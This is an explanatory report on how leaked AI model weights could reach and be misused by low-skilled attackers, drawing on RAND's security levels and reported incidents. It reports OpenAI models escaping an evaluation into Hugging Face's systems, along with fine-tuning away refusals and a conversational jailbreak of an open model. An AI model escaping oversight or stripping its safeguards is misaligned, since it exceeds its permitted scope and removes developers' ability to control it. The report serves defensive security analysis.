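# Theft and misuse of leaked AI model weights by less-skilled attackers

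## What model weights are and how they reach less-skilled attackers

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence model learns during training. Anyone with a copy of them and a large enough computer can run the model without its developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies therefore keep the weights of their most capable systems on their own servers and sell access to the output. Anyone who stole the weights, or received a stolen copy, could use the model without the developer monitoring them or being able to close their account. Public concern has centred on theft by rival states. People with little skill or money might also steal weights themselves, but it is far more plausible that they would download a copy someone else had stolen.

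### What it takes to run a model

A large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by arithmetic. It turns the words so far into lists of numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and ends with a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and they start out close to random. Training measures the error L in the model's prediction of the next fragment of some real text, then changes each weight w to w − η·∂L/∂w, where ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with that weight and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After an enormous number of these steps, the model's abilities are stored in billions of weights that have no meaning individually. The weights are saved as a set of files, which can be copied like any other files.

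RAND (2024), a study of how to secure frontier models (those that match or exceed the most capable of their time), cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model, called inference, cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Tokens are the fragments into which a model divides text, and four tokens make up about three words. At half a cent per thousand, $1,000 would pay for 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words.

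Besides the weights, RAND listed only two prerequisites for abusing a model: computing power for inference and the architecture, the plan of layers that the weights fit into. The architecture is hard to keep secret because more employees need to know it than need access to the weights, an engineer can memorize it, and an outsider may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. In practice, a user also needs the model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. With the wrong tokenizer, the model produces gibberish. The user also needs inference software to load the weights and do the arithmetic. Free programs do this for many published models, but somebody would first have to write the code for an unfamiliar architecture.

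Hardware is the larger obstacle for an amateur. RAND estimated that the weights of frontier models take up terabytes, while a home computer has tens of gigabytes of memory. The price per token understates this obstacle because it applies only once the user has bought or rented a machine big enough to hold the model.

In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, granted that someone holding the weights needs some understanding of machine learning, but called such needs "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. But almost anything looks easy next to a training run costing a hundred million dollars, and a difficulty that would delay a criminal company by less than a week could still stop one person with a laptop.

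### Changing the weights: fine-tuning and quantisation

Anyone who has the weights can also change them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a comparatively small set of examples. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights through small corrections, just as the original training did. A law firm might fine-tune a model to draft contracts in the firm's house style. The firm would pay only for the extra training, and the model would keep nearly everything it had already learned.

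Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. The software divides the weight by a chosen step, rounds the result to the nearest whole number, and stores that number. When the model runs, it multiplies the number by the step to get an approximation of the original weight. With a step of 0.05, a weight of 0.2371 is stored as 5 and comes back as 0.25. Four bits allow only sixteen stored values, so software usually chooses a separate step for each small block of weights. The rounding errors reduce the model's quality somewhat. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits, and one with a trillion weights drops from 2 terabytes to about 500 gigabytes. One person can quantise a model once and share the smaller files with everybody else.

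### Which safeguards travel with a copy

To guard against misuse, developers filter requests and answers on their own service, watch for suspicious patterns and ban accounts. They also train the model to refuse harmful requests, such as for help making a nerve agent. These refusals are part of the weights, so a copy of the weights includes them but not the other safeguards.

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and that it banned and reported accounts. Anthropic could do this because every request passed through its servers. If someone ran a copy of a model at home, Anthropic would not receive their requests and would have no account to ban.

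The refusals come with the download, but Nevo said in the same interview that a holder can fine-tune them away. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that with weights in the user's hands the safeguards "are gone". The filters and bans are gone at once, but the refusals stay until somebody removes them or gets past them. Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, got past the refusals of Kimi 2.6, a model with published weights, through conversation in an exercise that took a week. The practical question is how much labour and knowledge removing the refusals takes, and whether each user has to repeat the work.

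Much of the risk also depends on which version of a model leaks. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes the "helpful-only" versions that developers keep internally, which lack the public model's guardrails and which researchers use to measure the worst it could do. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of such a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, the most popular site for sharing models. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* quotes OpenAI as saying the models were running "with reduced cyber refusals for evaluation purposes". A thief who took a version like that would have far fewer refusals to remove, or none.

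### Theft, leak, open release, stolen access and distillation

News reports and draft laws use "theft" for several different events, and only some of them put weights into new hands.

Strictly speaking, theft means taking weights without permission. Intruders seem to have done this in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that runs openly available models for other businesses. Inc. Russia lists AI model weights among the data that the company said attackers had compromised. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), citing Bloomberg, instead mentions "partially created" models. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) mentions only datasets and "other AI-related data". None of the three reports identifies whose models they were. The best guess, given the company's business, is that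 they were customers' adapted versions of open models.

Weights leak when they become available beyond the people permitted to hold them, whether or not anyone broke in. LLaMA, a language model that Meta was sharing with selected researchers, leaked onto the internet in March 2023. Weights can also be stolen without leaking more widely, for example if an intelligence service took them and kept them to itself.

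A model is called open-weight if its developer publishes the weights on purpose, and closed if the developer keeps the weights and offers access only through its own or a partner's service. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model. Moonshot says K3 trails the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some closed frontier models at certain tasks. RAND observed that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value.

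Stolen access is the use of a model through another person's account, key or login. The weights stay where they are, the service's filters keep working, and the owner can cancel the key. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) uses the slang term LLMjacking for hackers' resale of access through compromised keys. Fireworks suspected its intruders of a similar motive, selling illicit model usage to third parties, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers' chats*. A single company's breaches may therefore have involved theft of both weights and access, and it takes some care to tell which one a headline refers to.

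Distillation is training a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's abilities, often at much lower cost, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling their models. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities but none of its weights, although the bill described in the article is called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act.

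Distillation on this scale takes a company's resources, but amateurs can still get the results. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models rests on capabilities extracted from American ones, and Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models. When they publish a model with extracted capabilities, amateurs can lawfully download part of a closed model's ability for free. Any estimate of the harm a leak would add has to use what is already available this way as its baseline.

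### Whether anyone has stolen a closed frontier model

As of early December 2026, no public report confirms that outsiders have stolen the full weights of a closed frontier model. In autumn 2026, Alper wrote in the Reuters article *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases are known of malicious actors stealing weights, but named none. Alper was reporting on letters in which Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked the leading American AI companies for data on every known attempt at such theft. In 2024, RAND knew of one clear, irreversible leak of a model that ranked with the best of its day, LLaMA, and a second, more debatable one, of a model from the French company Mistral. Neither leak is known to have involved outsiders breaking into the developer's systems.

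None of the incidents reported in autumn 2026 establishes that model weights were stolen. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer in October over a recording device hidden in a conference room, but the company said it had "no indications" that he had wrongly accessed or taken model weights, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Hired or friendly testers also got into Anthropic's Slack, which thezvi's *AI #192* calls the scariest hack of the period, but they reached internal messages rather than weights. On 4 December, the Financial Times reported that security assessments place OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five levels of protection. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* explains that defences at that level can deter criminals but may not stop a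 state. The finding concerns vulnerability to theft, not an actual theft, and Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* notes that Reuters could not verify it.

A lack of public reports is weak evidence that no model weights have been stolen. Copying leaves the original in place, so a company may not notice a theft, or may notice and not disclose it. The lack of reports is stronger evidence that stolen weights haven't reached less-skilled attackers. A state that stole weights would have good reason to keep them secret, but if thousands of amateurs can find a copy, journalists and the developer probably can too. A private sale within a small group falls between these cases, and nobody outside the group might hear of it for some time.

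### From the server to the amateur

The person who misuses stolen weights need not be the person who stole them. A second-hand user is someone who runs leaked weights that another party obtained. Downloading a leaked file can take far less skill than breaking into a frontier developer, just as watching a pirated film takes less skill than robbing a film studio. A security assessment showing that amateurs cannot break in therefore rules out theft by amateurs, but not their misuse of weights that someone else has leaked.

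Before an amateur can misuse a closed model's weights, someone has to obtain them and someone has to package them in a form that ordinary software can run. The amateur then has to find a copy and get it to do something harmful. The first two steps need to happen only once, and anyone in the world with the ability can do them, but each new user has to do the last two themselves.

| Step | Who must manage it | Sections that bear on it |
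|---|---|---|
| Weights obtained | One capable thief, or one careless or disloyal holder | How protecting weights differs from protecting ordinary data; Expert assessments of who could steal weights; Reported break-ins and unauthorised access at AI companies |
| Weights packaged | One competent engineer | What happened after earlier models and attack tools leaked; How copies circulate and what it costs to run them |
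| Copy found | Every user | What happened after earlier models and attack tools leaked; How copies circulate and what it costs to run them |
| Copy used for harm | Every user | How copies circulate and what it costs to run them; Experiments on removing safeguards from model weights; Studies of what low-skilled users gain from capable models |

The section on company policies and laws concerns the first step and whatever anyone can still do once a copy is loose.

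Model weights need to be packaged before an amateur can easily use them, a step that outsiders can overlook. This is routine for published models. A common file format called GGUF stores the weights with a chat template, which sets how the software lays out a conversation for the model, and the user's program can run the model from that file. A stolen closed model might arrive as raw files in the developer's private format, with no tokenizer and no public software for its architecture. Those files would be of very little use to an amateur until a competent engineer had solved these problems.

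Downloading models packaged by strangers can expose users to malware. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that a researcher named Düzgün examined 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five that carried hidden Windows malware or instructions to run malicious code. In the best-studied case, the attackers had attached a password-stealing program to a GGUF file and altered the chat template so that every answer opened with a command to launch it. The model otherwise worked normally, and the malware ran only if the user carried out the command. Users had downloaded the five repositories 2,428 times, though this doesn't show how many infections resulted. Five is a tiny share of the repositories examined, but Hugging Face is a public site that researchers can scan. A leaked frontier model passed around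 in private would not get that inspection.

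## How protecting weights differs from protecting ordinary data

Companies have decades of practice in protecting customer databases, password files and source code, the program text that software developers write. Model weights are also files on a server, so much of that practice carries over. The main differences are these:

| Property | Customer database | Password file | Source code | Frontier model weights |
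|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Usually gigabytes | Usually less than a database | Usually less than a database | Hundreds of gigabytes to terabytes |
| Constant use | Staff and software look up records all day | The service checks it at every login | Programmers edit it; the product may run without it | Servers use the weights for every answer |
| Partial copy | Every record is useful | One working password can be enough | A fragment can reveal a flaw | Usually useless if whole layers are missing |
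| Degraded copy | Correct records stay useful | A wrong character ruins a password | A wrong character can stop the program | Rounded weights work almost as well |
| Change after theft | Possible for card numbers, impossible for birth dates | Easy | The company can fix flaws but not recall the text | Impossible for the stolen copy |
| Who is harmed | Customers and the company | Account holders and the company | Mostly the company | The company and strangers |
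| How the owner finds out | Fraud, extortion or a sale | Strange logins | Logs, or the text appearing online | Logs, or a copy appearing online |

### What a thief gets

RAND chose to study weights because they combine the results of all the expensive steps in making a model. Training GPT-4 took an estimated several thousand GPU-years (a GPU-year is one year's work by one of the processors that train models). The training data reportedly exceeded 10 terabytes, and researchers also had to work out how to make training succeed at that scale. Reproducing the weights independently would require all of this, but someone who copies the file only has to run the finished model, which costs little by comparison.

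Few files are worth as much on their own as a model's weights, because someone who copies the weights has the product. Thieves who copy a bank's source code, by contrast, don't get its deposits, customers or licence.

RAND also had a practical reason for focusing on weights. AI companies collect much of their training data from public sources or buy it from commercial sellers, so they don't have exclusive control of it. The weights are the expensive part that a company can realistically keep to itself.

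### Size

The size of a weight file follows from a simple formula:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Parameters are a model's individual weights. Developers of closed models rarely publish how many their models have, so this example uses an open-weight model. *GLM-5.1*, a Hugging Face page from the Chinese developer Z.ai, lists the model at 754 billion parameters. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per parameter, the weights would take up 1.508 terabytes. This matches the 1.51 terabytes that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) gives for the published files in *GLM-5.1*. At 4 bits per parameter, the model would take up about 0.38 terabytes.

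A database of 10 million customers, with a kilobyte on each, takes up 10 gigabytes. The model is about 150 times as large at 16 bits per weight and 38 times as large at 4 bits per weight.

The large size of model weights helps the defender because a large transfer takes longer and is easier to notice. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, copying the customer database would take 80 seconds, while copying the 16-bit weights would take about 3 hours and 20 minutes. RAND assumed that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying "easier to monitor or prevent". A developer can also cap how much data leaves the machines holding the weights. With a cap of 10 gigabytes a day, an attacker could copy out the database in one day but would need 151 days for the weights. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business,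 while others thought them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate use.

The size of model weights helps protect them only if someone is monitoring for theft. Otherwise, an amateur who finds an exposed copy can wait three hours for the download to finish. Size is also little obstacle to an employee with physical access, since a pocket-sized drive can hold 1.5 terabytes.

Model weights may also be easier to compress than defenders have assumed. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that weights can be compressed far more than standard practice suggests, although they ran their main tests on small open models.

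RAND expected frontier models to keep growing substantially, which would strengthen the protection their size provides. Z.ai's models give mixed evidence of such growth. Willison (2026) reported in *GLM-5* that the model of that name was 1.51 terabytes, twice the size of its predecessor. Four months later, his *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* (2026) gave the same size for a model that he ranked above its open rivals. One company's models can't establish a trend for the industry, but these show that a model can improve without its file growing.

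Once a copy of the weights is public, their size no longer gives the developer any warning. People can leave the download running overnight without worrying about monitoring, though they still need enough memory to run the model. Size therefore mainly helps developers that are already watching their networks, by giving them more time to notice a transfer.

### Partial and degraded copies

A thief who gets half of a customer database can use every record in it, but half of a weight file is usually much less than half as useful as the whole file. A language model processes its input through all its layers in order, so if the last third of the layers is missing, the calculation stops before it produces an answer. Interrupting a transfer of weights halfway may therefore prevent nearly all of the damage, which is rarely true of customer records.

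There are exceptions. GLM-5.1 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which many layers contain a large number of separate blocks of weights, called experts. The model uses only a few of them for each token, so only 40 billion of its 754 billion parameters are active at a time. The Hugging Face user 0xSero offers a version, *GLM-5.1-444B*, with about 40 percent of the parameters removed. But whoever makes such a version starts with the complete model and can choose which experts to delete, while a thief whose transfer breaks off can't choose which weights are missing. The existence of the smaller version also doesn't prove that it works well.

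A model can still work when its weights contain small errors throughout, which is different from having pieces missing. By contrast, a password with one wrong character fails, and a program with one wrong character may not run. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.1 NVFP4* (2026) describes a version of the model with most of its experts reduced to 4 bits. It scored 85.02 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 85.61 for an 8-bit version. On a test of scientific programming, it scored slightly higher than the 8-bit version, 47.34 to 47.14, so some of these small differences are probably chance. NVIDIA was testing its own work and did not compare the result with the 16-bit original, so the total loss could be somewhat larger. Still, a developer would be unwise to treat a compressed copy as less sensitive than the original.

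### Constant use

A company can keep a valuable archive on a disk in a vault, but a developer can't do this with a model it sells, because customers expect to reach it online at any hour. RAND pointed out that this limits how far a developer can isolate the weights. Even RAND's highest security level, which calls for storage completely cut off from outside networks, makes an exception for production use. Serving millions of people also takes many machines, often in several data centres, and the weights have to be on all of them or split among them. More machines mean more software to update and more accounts that an attacker could take over.

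RAND's list of settings where weights need protection includes the public service, training, research, internal use and installations on another organisation's premises. Researchers may copy a model to another server for an experiment. RAND's second level of protection allows for copies that nobody tracks centrally, provided that the company applies the same security rules to all of them. If a forgotten copy has weaker protection, an attacker can steal the weights from it even when the main copy is well protected.

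Customer databases and password files are in constant use too, but a well-designed service stores only a hash of each password, the result of a calculation that is very hard to reverse. The service repeats the calculation when somebody logs in. A thief who copies the hashes still has to guess the passwords.

Developers have no equally routine protection for weights, because the processor has to multiply the actual numbers. Encrypting the file protects it on a disk, but ordinary servers decrypt it to run the model. Confidential computing would reduce this exposure by keeping data encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for production.

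Although a model's weights are in constant use, people using the model need only its answers, whereas an employee who answers customers' calls has to see their records. The developer can therefore build interfaces that run the model without letting users or most staff read out the weights. Researchers sometimes need more direct access, and RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have it. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

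### Why nobody can recall a leaked model

A stolen password is useful only as long as a server accepts it, so resetting the password makes the stolen one useless. Banks can cancel card numbers in the same way.

Stolen weights keep working without anyone's permission, even if the developer no longer exists. If the developer finds that the model gives dangerous help with some task and retrains it, the stolen copy stays as it was. No one has a list of the private computers where people have saved the files. Takedown requests can remove public links, and watermarks may help trace a copy's origin, but neither deletes what people have already downloaded.

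Leaks of some ordinary data are just as permanent. Nobody can change their date of birth or medical history after a breach, and a company can't make readers forget its source code. Weights differ because they are also a general-purpose tool. A stolen medical record exposes one patient, but people can use a copy of a capable model repeatedly, for purposes the developer never considered.

The harm a leak adds may still shrink over time. According to Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If the trend continued, the computing power needed after t months would be

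C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/8)

where C(0) is the amount needed at the time of the leak. After two years it would be one eighth of that amount. Other developers could then match the leaked model much more cheaply, and if some of them published their weights, the old leak would matter less. The leaked model itself would be no weaker, so the extra danger would be greatest in the period before comparable models became available to everyone.

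### Who bears the harm and how the owner finds out

The theft of a customer database harms the customers as well as the company, but the company usually knows who they are and can warn them, as many countries' laws require. When model weights leak, the developer loses sales and part of its lead over competitors. If somebody then uses the model in a cyberattack, the victims may never have dealt with the developer, and it can't warn them in advance because it doesn't know who they will be.

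This affects how much a company has reason to spend on security. Suppose, with invented figures, that a measure costs $30 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a leak by two percentage points. If a leak would cost the company $1 billion, the measure saves it an expected $20 million, which is less than the price. If the leak would also cost other people $2 billion, the expected saving for everyone is $60 million, twice the price. More generally, RAND considered it reasonable for companies to set their own security goals when mainly their own money is at stake, but saw a problem when the consequences for society are broad.

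The loss to other people is the uncertain part of this calculation because it should include only the marginal risk, the risk a leak adds beyond what available models and other tools already allow.

The developer may also take longer to learn of its loss. Fraudulent charges can reveal stolen card numbers, and unfamiliar logins can reveal stolen passwords. Misuse of stolen weights gives the developer no such sign, so it has to catch the copying as it happens, find evidence of it later, or wait for a copy to surface. RAND's lowest security level requires a log of which accounts opened the weights and when, and its second level requires logs that nobody can edit. Logs help only if somebody reads them, and they cover only the copies the developer knows it has. RAND also warned that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years. If the first sign is a public copy,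 amateurs may be downloading it by the time the developer starts to investigate.

### The contrast with algorithmic insights

AI companies' algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how for making models better or cheaper, are also valuable but harder to protect than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that companies generally cannot isolate an insight as a single digital artifact, because it may exist in code, documents, messages and several researchers' memories at once. Some of the most important insights are also short, so size does not protect them. Participants in the study's expert workshop thought that somebody could give away an idea like the attention mechanism, which today's language models use to relate each word to the others, in a phone call or a chat at a party. The study's main remedy is to divide up knowledge so that fewer people know a complete technique,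 whereas a developer can protect weights by keeping them in a few controlled places.

An insight is therefore easier to steal than a weight file, but much harder for an amateur to use. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that weights give an adversary a capability that works immediately, while a training recipe needs computing power, data and engineers. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to make later answers more useful. Anyone who stole the technique before its publication could have improved every model they trained afterwards, but would still have had to train one. The technique could be worth more than any single model to a rival company or a state, but it would be worth little to somebody with a few thousand dollars unless they found a buyer.

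Techniques for improving a finished model are a partial exception. Many are cheap, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that they could help small teams or even individuals get more out of publicly available models. Stolen weights can also expose some of the developer's insights, since their structure and values offer clues to how they were made. Working out those insights takes expertise that most second-hand users neither have nor need.

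### How far ordinary security is enough

RAND's findings suggest that protecting weights is largely familiar security work. An intruder who wants weights still needs a login, a badly configured server or help from an insider, and companies have long known how to guard against all of those. Only five of the 38 attack methods RAND lists are specific to AI, and it expected most security experts to recognise the majority of the list. One of its examples is the breach of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for that flaw had been available for more than two years.

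RAND's two lowest security levels consist mainly of good standard practice, such as prompt software updates, secure logins and control over copies. Its experts largely agreed on these measures. RAND advised companies at this stage to use established security products rather than build their own, which are more likely to introduce new flaws. Keeping amateurs out is close to an ordinary security problem, because an amateur would probably depend on an exposed credential or an open server. Insiders require more than the second level, which doesn't cover them, and RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. But banks and defence contractors have long dealt with disloyal employees, so that problem isn't new either.

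The objection is weaker on how much security is enough. A retailer can tolerate an occasional breach because it can cancel cards, reset passwords and compensate customers. A developer has no comparable way to recover from a leak. Even a developer concerned only about misuse by amateurs would have to protect the weights against much more skilled people who might publish or sell them. Criminal groups and disgruntled employees are more likely than states to release a copy that amateurs could download, and stopping them takes considerably more than the standard security practices that keep amateurs out.

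## Expert assessments of who could steal weights

Estimates of who could steal a closed frontier model's weights rest on expert judgement, because there is no confirmed theft to study. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed estimates. It lists 38 kinds of attack that could bring someone closer to a model's weights, and scores how feasible each is for five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to major states. The scores suggest that amateurs have few ways of stealing weights themselves, but don't cover what happens to the weights after a more capable attacker has stolen them.

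### How the experts reached their scores

RAND interviewed 32 people. Eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies, and six held other senior posts at such companies. The rest were six government specialists in national security, six prominent experts from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier developers, and two specialists in insider threats. Nearly half therefore worked for the kind of company whose defences they were judging, so they knew those defences well but also had a stake in how easy theft appeared.

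The researchers collected possible attacks from the interviews, academic papers, government documents, security companies' reports and the press. They kept an attack on the list if they found a case of it working in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public. The 38 attacks fall into nine categories, including running unauthorised code, recruiting insiders and breaking into buildings.

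The experts first gave their own estimates, then reviewed the researchers' provisional scores and discussed them in person at workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were mistaken. An undisputed score could therefore mean that the experts broadly agreed with it or that few had looked at it. Some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the published scores are rough syntheses rather than averages.

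The experts agreed much more about amateurs and criminals than about states, and more about digital attacks than about physical break-ins or recruiting insiders. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo said that there are tens of thousands of examples a year of attacks by the two lowest classes of attacker, and that capable companies can usually detect and stop them. He recalled a 15-year-old who hacked the US Department of Defense in 1999, but thought a repeat quite unlikely today. Experts can therefore draw on many past attacks when they assess amateurs, although nearly all of those attacks had targets other than model weights.

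### Five classes of attacker

Nevo and colleagues call their classes operational capacities, numbered OC1 to OC5. An OC1 operation is roughly what one person with limited professional expertise in security could do in several days with up to $1,000, starting with no attack infrastructure and no access to the target organisation. OC1 also includes any less capable operation. An OC2 operation is roughly what one person who is broadly capable in security could do in several weeks with up to $10,000, starting with some infrastructure of their own but no access to the target.

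| Class | Name | People | Time | Budget | Starting advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million; much less for an insider | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access |
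| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

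The classes describe operations rather than people. An experienced hacker who tries the same trick on thousands of random targets counts as OC1, and a capable group that puts little effort into an attack counts as OC2. Each class can do everything the classes below it can do.

OC3 includes both large ransomware gangs and researchers at AI companies who know nothing about hacking and have no money to spend, but who start with access. Nevo and colleagues grouped them because defending against either takes a similar level of investment. The low scores for OC1 and OC2 therefore don't apply to unskilled people who already work at an AI company.

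### What amateurs could attempt

The scores run from 1 to 5, in steps of 20 percentage points. A score of 1 stands for a chance of success of up to 20 percent, 3 for 40 to 60 percent, and 5 for more than 80 percent. Of the 38 kinds of attack, 28 score 1 for OC1 and 23 score 1 for OC2. Counting the scores in Nevo and colleagues' table for all five classes gives this picture:

| Class | Attacks scoring above 1 | Attacks scoring 4 or 5 |
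|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 10 | 0 |
| OC2 | 15 | 2 |
| OC3 | 29 | 13 |
| OC4 | 37 | 18 |
| OC5 | 38 | 29 |

The biggest step is from OC2 to OC3. Bribery and extortion, for example, score 1 for both lower classes and 4 for OC3.

Three of the ten attacks open to OC1 score 3: exploiting software the company has not updated, deceiving employees, and using exposed passwords or keys. The other seven score 2. They are exploiting publicly reported flaws that lack a full fix, cracking passwords, extending access the attacker already has, exploiting badly configured systems, finding less secure copies of the weights, prompting an AI system to run code, and planting portable devices. Most of these attacks depend on a lapse by the defender.

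An OC2 attacker has five more options, all with a score of 2. Two involve exploiting software flaws, either unreported flaws or flaws in machine-learning tools. The other three involve compromising something the company gets from outside: machine-learning components, other code, or services and equipment. The scores for exploiting outdated software and deceiving employees both rise to 4 for this class.

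An attack with a score of 1 could still succeed, although the study's text describes such attacks as likely infeasible. If an attack had a 10 percent chance of success and ten people tried it independently, at least one would succeed about 65 percent of the time. The text also gives the number of attack types feasible only for states as eight in one place and "about a dozen" in another, while the table has nine. The general pattern is more reliable than any single score.

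### What a score means

A score is the chance that one operation succeeds at one step against an average technology company with only widely available security. A step counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker steal the weights, even if several other steps remain. Breaking into a random employee's device that has no useful permissions would not count. The score also takes into account whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and risk.

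Nevo and colleagues are inconsistent about which attacker their scores describe. In a note under their table, they refer to an arbitrary member of the class, but in their longer explanation they refer to the member most capable of the attack. If the scores describe the most capable member, a score of 3 for OC1 would overstate what a typical amateur can do.

An actual theft usually takes several steps. If it takes three, each with an independent chance of 50 percent, the chance that one attempt succeeds is

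P = 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

or 12.5 percent. If ten people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.125)^10 ≈ 0.74

or about 74 percent. A theft that would probably defeat any one attacker becomes likely when enough people try.

This calculation isn't a reliable forecast for a frontier developer, partly because the attempts aren't independent. Suppose half of all companies are so careless that each attempt has a 25 percent chance of success, and the other half are so careful that no attempt works. The average chance is still 12.5 percent, but ten attempts on a randomly chosen company now succeed at least once only 47 percent of the time.

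The steps within an attempt aren't independent either. A company that neglects one precaution may well neglect others, so the three steps would tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the chance for a single attempt would be 50 percent. Each step's score also accounts for whether the attacker can complete the necessary earlier steps, so multiplying the scores counts some difficulties twice.

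Frontier developers also generally have better security than the average technology company that the estimate assumes. If that reduced the chance of success at each step to 10 percent, one attempt would have a 0.1 percent chance and ten would have about a 1 percent chance. But a famous developer would attract more attempts. Nevo also told Rodriguez and Harris that the software and hardware behind machine learning are "shockingly insecure" compared with other infrastructure. A thousand independent attempts at 0.1 percent would bring the chance back up to 63 percent, but attempts by a thousand amateurs using the same few tricks on the same defences would be far from independent.

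### The five security levels

Nevo and colleagues used the scores to define five levels of protection, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. They generally placed each defence in the lowest level whose attacker class scored above 1 for the attack that the defence guards against. They then adjusted the placements with the experts.

| Level | What a system at this level should withstand | Examples of what the level adds |
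|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely thwarts amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor logins, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Likely thwarts most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Likely thwarts cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) | An insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Likely thwarts most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Limits on outgoing data built into hardware, four independent layers |
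| SL5 | Could plausibly claim to thwart most top-priority operations by the top institutions (OC5) | Weights on a fully isolated network except in production, eight independent layers |

The study's wording is more cautious for the higher security levels. According to the study, no company could reach SL5 in 2024, and some experts thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL1 should likely thwart amateurs, but Nevo and colleagues also warn that it is unreliable against all but the most trivial attackers.

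SL2 is therefore the more sensible minimum for keeping amateurs from stealing weights themselves. Stopping the criminal groups and insiders who could supply amateurs with a copy requires at least SL3. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or below that level.

### Whether amateur thieves matter

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee thinks thefts by low-skilled attackers are very unlikely unless cyberattack becomes much easier than defence. Even then he would not worry about them, because states would be "worse and scarier". He also argues that a thief could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because even a state like Russia lacks the processors and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. If the stolen model had not been released, he expects its developer would release it and outcompete the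 thief.

He is probably right that amateurs are unlikely to steal weights themselves. The scores support this, and by definition any defence that stops a state will also stop an amateur. A developer with a limited budget loses little by planning for states first, provided it doesn't leave simple gaps while working on advanced defences. Security is "roughly a weakest link kind of game", as Nevo put it in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, so a neglected password could still let an amateur in.

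States may well be the more dangerous thieves, but amateurs could still do harm with a copy that a state had stolen if it spread beyond that state. Banerjee expects states to avoid publishing stolen weights because doing so would cause serious diplomatic damage and the developer could easily recognise its own model, for example by having trained it to react to a secret passphrase. These are good reasons not to publish, but the weights could still leak by accident, and states have lost control of secret hacking tools before. Banerjee also considers that a thief might sell the weights to other countries, perhaps for more than $100 million. Each buyer could also lose them.

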